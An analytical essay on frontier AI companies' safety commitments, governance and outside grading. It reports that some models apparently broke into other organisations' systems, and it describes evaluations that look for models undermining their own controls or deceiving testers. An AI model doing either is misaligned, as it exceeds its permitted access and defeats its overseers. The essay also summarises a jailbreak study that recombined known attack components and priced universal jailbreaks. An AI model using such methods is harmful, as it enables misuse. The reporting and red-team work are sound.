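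The threshold also leaves a lot to judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Even if METR's baseline is the right one for Anthropic's policy, that range includes values on both sides of the threshold.

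### How the pause pledges changed

Anthropic's original policy was stricter about what would happen if its safety measures fell behind. In the clause PC Gamer quotes, the company said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

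The February 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has kept a few narrower commitments that depend on its competitors. Outside those cases, it says it "would strongly consider pausing".

Anthropic had already made smaller retreats. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter security, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people that security had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic can't expect outsiders to take its reasons on trust when it lowers a standard just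 before having to meet it.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own.

| Developer | Earlier pledge | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safety measures can't keep up | 2026: delay only under certain conditions about competitors |
| OpenAI | 2023: stop developing a model whose risk stays "critical" despite safeguards | 2025: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
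| Google DeepMind | 2024: put a model on hold, or add other protections, if safeguards aren't ready | 2025: may adopt some safeguards only if other developers do |
| Meta | 2025: stop developing a model with "critical" risks that it can't reduce | 2026: pledge weakened or dropped, according to the Future of Life Institute |

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised that if it relaxed safeguards in response to a less careful rival, it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment, and it would still keep stronger safeguards than the rival. This is better than an unconditional right to match the least careful competitor, although OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met these conditions.

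Anthropic gave three reasons for its own change. Its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed for later models, such as security against the world's best state hackers, which the research organisation RAND calls "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

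The argument about competitors is coherent. If the most careful developer stops and the rest continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer study the strongest models. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", and it withdrew the promise before it ever had to pause.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard any such commitment by an AI developer as worthless. Anthropic had always described the policy as open to revision and it changed the text publicly, so it didn't break the policy's own rules. It also chose not to keep the pledge in name only by defining the later safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them. Semafor reports that a board member defended the new flexibility as better than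 "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But the critics are right about the purpose of the pledge. Like the ropes that held Ulysses, it was meant to bind Anthropic even if the company later wanted to be released.

### When a conditional pledge would apply

Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay cover "highly capable" models, meaning those over the threshold for automated research. There are three cases:

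- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.
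- A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. It will then make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first case is unlikely, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second fails if even one competitor with such a model is careless. If there were four such competitors, each with an independent 70% chance of being able to make the argument, the chance that all four could make it would be only 24% (0.7^4). Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them.

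Critics object that a conditional pledge binds no one, because two developers who each promise to stop if the other does can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their word. The Future of Life Institute found the same problem in the broader statements of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had supported the option of a slowdown or pause, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. None offered to go first. The proposals also did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

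Conditional promises can still be useful. Arms-control treaties consist largely of such promises, and they can work when each side can check what the other is doing. A developer that has publicly agreed to match its competitors' restraint also finds it harder to refuse once they hold back. But someone must be able to verify that restraint, and no developer can arrange this alone.

Laws have made parts of the frameworks compulsory. California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and California can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework. The threat of a fine makes promises more credible but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses these laws in separate compliance documents, so its more ambitious policy remains voluntary.

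In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their commitments to the Biden administration, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI's was the highest, at 83%. The average for protecting models against theft was only 17%. Companies have good reason not to disclose their defences, so the low score probably reflects secrecy as well as neglect.

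### Who can stop a release

A promise about releases also needs someone who can enforce it against the chief executive. OpenAI once seemed to have the strongest arrangement for this, because a nonprofit board controlled the company. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Pressure from investors and staff brought him back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out then left the board.

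The evidence is mixed on whether safety concerns led to Altman's dismissal, though people often remember it as a dispute about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they could not keep him out when the staff were ready to follow him elsewhere.

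In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation also has a safety and security committee that can halt a release. Inside the company, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leaders, who also answer for revenue and launch dates, can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to take that power away from them.

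At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on a risk report. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in it, can choose most of the board. The Trust usually learns of a decision on a risk report after the executives have made it. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a report and to approve the reviewers.

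The Trust has something close to a veto in one situation. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are creating the danger anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. This is a well-chosen safeguard, because a developer in a race can nearly always argue that somebody else would do the same. But the executives approve the report too, and can presumably influence how much it relies on that argument. When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the Trust's consent, and the Trust has not yet been tested against determined investors.

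Other developers depend more obviously on one person. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so the thresholds don't effectively restrain the company. At Google DeepMind, the institute couldn't tell which internal body, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

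Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension, citing national security. This is the clearest case of a leading model being stopped, and the decision came from outside the companies. Amodei wants a law that lets the government block dangerous releases, but with a defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports giving the government that power, but expects contested judgement calls under any process because the science of risk assessment is immature.

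### Whistleblowers

Employees often learn of problems before boards and regulators, who can act only on what they know. Anthropic's policy allows staff to report violations anonymously and to choose between recipients. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient has to be a board member. The company also promises to protect staff who report violations against retaliation, and to update the board quarterly on their reports.

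Non-disparagement agreements, in which employees promise not to criticise a company, can make such rules worthless. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign one or risk losing shares they had already earned, and the agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. OpenAI abandoned the practice after journalists exposed it. Anthropic now promises that no such clause will prevent people from raising safety concerns about the company or from revealing the clause itself. The freedom to reveal the clause matters because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether former employees are silent because they are content or because they signed an agreement.

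Anthropic also shares complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. Until July 2026, its policy promised the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic narrowed the group to protect very sensitive information as the company grew, and other staff still get a version with few passages removed. In July 2026, 200 people were less than 4% of the company's staff. A group that size is probably large enough to notice a misleading report, but an executive could choose people who were unlikely to complain.

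Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable on paper, but the Future of Life Institute found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute found no clear channel for whistleblowers at the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

### What the companies want from lawmakers

Executives who say competition prevents them from slowing down could support laws that would slow everyone down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps what is at stake, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He also thought no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

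Alex Bores, a New York legislator, replied that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in several states, including Massachusetts, that would require outside audits. Bores sponsored New York's AI safety law, and a political group partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made him its first target when he ran for Congress. He is therefore not neutral, but readers can check his complaint against the legislative record because it concerns specific bills.

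OpenAI says it is working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, and Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that his "preferred policy is to have one". That is useful, but it doesn't address the audits. Pachocki may well be sincere, since chief scientists don't usually direct lobbyists, but the lobbying still counts as the company's conduct.

Two California bills allow a more direct comparison. In 2024, Senate Bill 1047 would have required safety plans and outside audits for the most expensive models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported the bill, although his company has one of the weakest safety records among the leading developers. The governor vetoed it, but a milder bill focused on transparency became law in 2025 with Anthropic's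 endorsement.

A company can be worried about AI and still oppose a badly written bill, and it can reasonably prefer one national law to fifty state laws. That preference becomes suspicious if the company also tries to weaken the national law. The Future of Life Institute thinks OpenAI and Google DeepMind should align their political positions with their stated safety commitments.

Amodei's recent proposals are unusually specific. He wants a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators working inside companies, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and pace frontier development. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he would also let most state rules go further. Anthropic already does some of these things, so the law would impose new costs on its rivals as well as on Anthropic.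 This gives the company a commercial reason to support the law, but any careful developer that wanted its competitors to be careful too would have the same reason.

Political spending shows a similar division. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the main backers of Leading the Future, a group that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation is weaker evidence about OpenAI than the company's work against particular bills.

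### Costs the developers accepted

Anthropic's delay of its next model is some of the best evidence of a developer slowing down at its own expense. Amodei says the company had not yet met the standard of alignment and security it had set itself, and that no actual or suspected incident led to the decision. Lotz reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it needs to. After the February rewrite, Mowshowitz wrote that many people no longer expected Anthropic to do anything that would interfere much with its business plans. A six-week delay in such a close race probably does interfere with them. The delay came nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, so the company evidently didn't need the promise in order to wait, though nobody can insist that it wait next time.

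OpenAI has also paused its training, but only after the attack on Hugging Face. Altman told reporters that the attack had forced the pause and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" by all the leading developers, and he thought the companies still had to use the extra time to build serious preventive controls.

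The AI Futures Project estimated how much Anthropic's delay would slow AI development. It also modelled two versions of a waiting period during which a developer may not use a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law that would initially set the period at 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
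| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks until full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks until automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months; about 3.5–5 months |

Postponing the pretraining run has little effect because the company's research continues in the meantime, and the eventual model can presumably benefit from it. Lifland thinks the estimate of this delay is slightly too low and that all the figures are very uncertain. The figures measure what the world gains but not what Anthropic gives up. A late model can cost a company a lot of revenue even if it barely slows the field, and the main benefit may come from Anthropic using those weeks to protect and align the model.

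Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day waiting period grossly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when he should stop the car. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that reaching the most dangerous capabilities would take six more generations of Claude, in which case the waiting periods would total at most 84 days. Lifland also wants a halt, but he considers the experiment worthwhile, partly because developers need practice at this kind of restraint. The rule also has a gap, because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and therefore have to wait.

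Anthropic also lost money by limiting what customers may do with its models. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract. Outsiders could see this loss, unlike the one from the training delay. But restrictions on use are hard to enforce from a distance. When interviewers asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said that he didn't know how the military had used Claude. He maintained that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

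### Letting outsiders in

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything that bears on them, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders who know roughly what the company knows can publish their conclusions instead. Anthropic bars these evaluators from holding its shares. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

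METR's first report shows how much this arrangement allows. Anthropic said it had redacted heavily to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is better than most, since helping rivals catch up could make the race worse, but a company that only wanted to protect its business would say the same. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and indicate which findings depended on the missing material. It also published its doubt about whether Anthropic's models had already crossed a threshold, which was presumably unwelcome to the company. Because of the redactions, readers can learn what METR concluded but can't judge for themselves whether it was right.

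Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give outside researchers "employee level" access too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on narrower terms than Altman had promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. They will study training, testing and use inside the company, but only within an agreed scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.

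The assessors will publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo Research insisted on the right to publicly explain the limits of its work. This protects readers from a common problem with audits, which is that a clean report can sound reassuring when it omits what the auditors weren't allowed to see.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but thinks it may meet the weaker terms of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. He also praises OpenAI's choice of assessors and points out that the company admitted them voluntarily. OpenAI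 could still keep Altman's promise by widening their access when the pilots end. Until a law like the one Amodei proposes requires resident evaluators, each company will decide whether to invite them back.

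## How outside groups grade the companies, and how far the grades can be trusted

Many more people will see a letter grade than will read a report by evaluators working inside a developer. The best-known grades come from the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year to put "reputational pressure" on the companies. The fourth edition came out in July 2026, and the institute still listed it as the latest in December. The institute stopped collecting evidence for that edition on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer or Anthropic's later training delay.

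### How the AI Safety Index works

The July edition covers nine developers. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (six indicators), current harms (nine), safety frameworks (four), existential safety (four), governance and accountability (four), and information sharing (ten). Existential safety covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The Future of Life Institute arrives at its grades in six steps:

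1. Staff collect public evidence on each indicator, such as research papers, company policies, test results and news reports.
2. They send every company a 35-question survey to fill the gaps. Five of the nine answered.
3. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, read the evidence. Each grades only the domains they know about.
4. For each domain, a reviewer gives every company a letter, judging it against a fixed standard and not against its rivals. Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters.
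5. The institute turns the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades for each domain.
6. It averages the six domain scores, giving each the same weight.

The last step gives a domain with four indicators the same weight as one with ten. If reviewers treated all indicators within a domain equally, each governance indicator would make up 4.2% of the total (1/24) and each information-sharing indicator only 1.7% (1/60). But reviewers could weight indicators differently, so outsiders can't tell how much each one counted.

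### What the letters hide

Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The last four columns of the table below are recalculated from the published letter grades for each domain.

| Developer | Reported score | Existential safety | Average of six letters | Without existential safety | Without information sharing | Without current harms |
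|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | 2.55 | 2.80 | 2.40 | 2.52 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | 2.10 | 2.26 | 1.98 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.80 | 1.94 |
| Meta | 1.32 | F | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
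| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Anthropic's six letter grades were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. They average 2.55 on the institute's scale ((2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6), but the company's reported score is 2.66. All nine reported scores are higher than the letter averages, apparently because the institute rounds down when it turns a score into a letter. Anthropic got a C+ (2.3) overall although 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7), and xAI failed although it was only 0.05 short of a D-. An F for existential safety can therefore stand for an average of almost 0.7, so it doesn't mean that every reviewer failed the company.

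OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute lists it as a C in its main table, which fits the rounding, but as a C+ in the text of the results. A difference this small means very little. If five reviewers graded OpenAI in one domain and one of them changed a C to a B-, the domain score would rise by 0.14 (0.7 / 5) and the overall score by about 0.02, just enough for a C+. The order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud means even less, since their scores are 0.01 apart and their letter grades would put Alibaba Cloud ahead.

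The order of the top four is much more solid, because it stays the same whichever domain is left out. Without the current harms domain, xAI overtakes both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on letter grades, though the three would be roughly level after allowing for rounding. So xAI's seventh place depends heavily on things its products have done, such as Grok generating sexualised images of people, including minors, which seems a fair reason for a low place.

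Averaging also lets openness make up for a poor plan. Anthropic's overall C+ includes a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. For someone who mainly fears losing control of AI, the existential-safety grades alone are the relevant ones, and none is higher than a D+. The institute writes in its summary that no company "exceeds C-", which is true but a little confusing, because it suggests that some company got a C-.

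### Safety, openness or agreement

Two of the six domains, safety frameworks and information sharing, mostly grade what companies publish, and they make up a third of the total. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, can't verify what companies say, and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Only four of the 37 indicators are standard tests of how models behave. If the indicators within each domain were weighted equally, these four would account for about 7% of the total (4/9 × 1/6). eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) sensibly advises readers to treat the grades as a guide to how companies are run, not as a certificate that a particular model is safe.

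The reviewers considered companies' conduct where someone had exposed it. They found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies. But such findings depend on journalists and former staff exposing cases, which happens more at famous companies. Nobody had reported any retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers gave these companies a little credit for that, while others thought there was nothing to grade.

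Some indicators also reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with the institute. One measures whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another measures whether it endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, one of the institute's own projects. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that more than 120,000 people signed it, including the chief executive of Z.ai.

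This can't have changed the results much. If all the indicators had equal weight, the two together would be worth at most 0.14 points (4.3 × 2/60), much less than the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody from the leadership of the other eight companies signed the statement, and Z.ai still got a D for information sharing and an F for existential safety.

Existential safety matters more, because it makes up a sixth of the total and rests on the assumption that advanced AI might escape human control. The institute criticises Mistral because the company's leaders play down this danger. Someone who shares the leaders' view would see an honest difference of opinion, not a failing. The grade is reasonable evidence that Mistral's leaders aren't worried about extinction, but not that its current products are dangerous.

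The Future of Life Institute says it picked reviewers with expertise and no conflicts of interest. Several have strong public positions. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. David Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed. On the index's web page, Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". The institute also quotes Stuart Russell there, who believes companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is "demonstrably unsafe". His claim goes further than the weakened pause pledges, which allow such a release in some circumstances but contain no plan for one.

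Russell told Cumming that he wants proof that the annual risk of losing control is at most one in a hundred million, the requirement for nuclear reactors. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk, more than 10% within a decade, is roughly 1% a year, or a million times Russell's limit. A panel that applied this limit strictly would have failed every company on existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, so at least some reviewers were more generous.

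A panel that is generally hard on AI companies would lower all the grades without changing the order. But reviewers could distort the ranking by favouring companies whose leaders share their fears, which would help Anthropic. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for its military work and for "racing towards recursive self-improvement", which is some evidence against such favouritism. However, the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so nobody outside can check whether the campaigners graded differently from the others. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about companies they sometimes work with. The institute could still publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming anyone.

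### Missing documents and Chinese law

DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai are the hardest companies to grade. None of them has published a safety framework. Such documents began as voluntary promises in the United States, while Chinese companies deal more with binding rules, which require them to register algorithms, assess security before launch and label AI-generated content. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, and can suspend a service. They also use officially voluntary standards to judge whether a company has followed the law. A Chinese developer may therefore do a good deal of safety work for regulators without describing it in any public document.

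This reasonably excuses some of the missing documents, but not the ones that matter most to people worried about catastrophe. According to a summary of Chinese law that the Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers, no binding national regulation or standard in China explicitly covers the extreme risks of the most advanced AI, though the government has signalled that standards are coming. A company can obey every rule on labelling and security without testing whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. The institute calls leaving this entirely to the government "complete passivity".

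The three companies also differ more than their grades suggest. Z.ai promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but it hasn't done so. Its Chinese rivals Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek never signed, and unlike Z.ai, they didn't answer the institute's survey. Alibaba Cloud did better than reviewers expected on safety benchmarks and was more open than its peers about signs of misalignment in its models. Both it and Z.ai got a C- for current harms, above Meta and xAI. DeepSeek's D- in that domain reflects poor benchmark results as well as a lack of disclosure.

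Mistral has no published framework either, and it finished below all three Chinese companies. Yet it is based in the European Union, which does regulate extreme AI risks, and it signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice. National law therefore can't explain every missing document. Public statements by Mistral's leaders point to a lack of concern. DeepSeek has mostly been silent, so it may not care about extreme risks, or it may discuss them only with regulators.

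The scores of the Chinese companies have also moved a lot. DeepSeek scored 0.37 in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition, 1.02 that December and 0.47 in July 2026. Chinese law may explain the rise, since the December edition credited it with holding companies to a higher minimum standard than Western companies had on some indicators. But the reviewers received a summary of Chinese law again in 2026, and the score fell by more than half.

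The institute had added two indicators to the current-harms domain, on major incidents and on military use. DeepSeek's grade in that domain would have had to drop from about an A to a D- (0.55 × 6 = 3.3 points) to account for the whole fall, which is very unlikely. The panel more likely changed its mind about how much credit a company deserves for obeying the law. In its 2026 recommendations, the institute says the ratings of all three Chinese companies "largely" reflect the country's regulations rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. If so, the ratings are poor evidence of how concerned the companies are about safety.

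### Grading the promises alone

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, grades only the companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion might be whether a company states the greatest risk it will accept. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't address and 100% if it could hardly be better. Wording such as "we will" earns a higher score than "we may consider".

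Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of its rivals' best practices would score 51%, so companies could improve their frameworks a lot without inventing anything. In risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks, that company would score 75%, against a median of 20%.

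The reviewers who graded the companies' safety frameworks published the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores, unlike the reviewers of the AI Safety Index, so anyone who disagrees with a score can find exactly where. But their criteria are quite narrow. They cover whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could score well with a danger threshold that is far too high. A company could also ignore its own framework. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. Its draft framework had included specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds on hacking tests.

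G42, a company from Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The scoring may have been fair, since a company that gets advice from SaferAI will naturally include the things SaferAI looks for. But if good advice on drafting can lift a company above Google DeepMind, the ranking is a weak guide to which company is safer. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because it covers the company's May 2025 policy and Anthropic has since replaced its pause pledge.

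One person, Zach Stein-Perlman, ran AI Lab Watch. He says he worries that powerful AI will cause an existential catastrophe. He listed things companies could do to reduce that risk and gave each company a percentage in several categories. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman still thought the numbers were much better than nothing, which is probably right for large differences between companies' scores. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so it now mainly records how things stood then.

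In a July 2025 copy of the site, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning for dangerous AI, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%. On sharing information about risks, OpenAI got 32% and Google DeepMind 13%. A single overall ranking would not show that Google DeepMind was well ahead of OpenAI on planning but well behind it on sharing information.

These rankings agree partly because they share material. The AI Safety Index takes its framework indicators and much of the evidence for them from SaferAI, and it uses Stein-Perlman's list of published safety research. The Index's reviewers do their own grading, but they may well have missed anything SaferAI overlooked. Three scorecards with Anthropic near the top are therefore weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be.

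### Attacking the models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tests AI models by attacking them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the group's researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and wrote software to recombine them. They sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models, asking for help with harmful tasks such as chemical, biological and computer attacks. They called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal one.

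Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all domains and $24 for computer attacks. Finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

| Grader and subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute: overall conduct (out of 4.3) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
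| Stelling and colleagues: written framework | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Stein-Perlman: planning for dangerous AI | 14% | 0% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*: cost to jailbreak | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 | Under $300 | Not tested | $58 |

Graders disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind because they count different things. Stelling and colleagues, who compare the companies' frameworks, credit Meta for describing in detail how a catastrophe might happen and how it would monitor released models, while Google DeepMind's framework leaves more to the company's discretion. The two frameworks score only one point apart, which is too small a gap to matter. Graders who also count safety research and reports on individual models put Google DeepMind well ahead.

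Google DeepMind's result in the jailbreak tests is more surprising. The AI Safety Index gave the company a C+ for risk assessment, the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI, yet breaking its model cost at most about a fiftieth as much as breaking theirs. Different model versions can't explain this, because the index and the tests both covered Gemini 3.1 Pro. The likely reason is that the grade measures how well a company looks for dangers, and a company can look carefully and still release a model with weak safeguards. For judging the risk of terrorists using AI, the jailbreak results therefore deserve more weight than the grade.

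The jailbreak tests are much less useful for judging the risk of loss of control. They measure how well a model resists people who want to misuse it, not what it does when nobody is trying to trick it. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two best results, and in the same month both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. FAR.AI also didn't test any Chinese models, so its results can't show whether DeepSeek's undisclosed safeguards are good or bad.

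FAR.AI also warns that its list is a minimum standard and that passing it does not certify a model as secure. The prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expert knowledge increased the number of successful jailbreaks about tenfold. Other tests can also give different results. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from a company that sells security products, ranks a newer Grok model third, behind two Claude models. xAI may have improved its safeguards between versions, or F5 Labs may have used attacks that Grok happens to resist.

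FAR.AI had worked with the two winners, OpenAI and Anthropic, before. In 2025 it found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and helped the companies address them, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). The test counts successful attacks, which leaves little room for favouritism. It is more likely that both companies had already learned to block the kinds of attack FAR.AI's researchers know best, in which case the gap would be smaller against an attacker with different ideas. But a careful developer should let outsiders attack its models and then fix the weaknesses they find.

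## Whether competition favours the less cautious

If caution slows a developer down, the developers most likely to build AGI will tend to be the careless ones, and observers should not expect to find a company that is both capable and careful.

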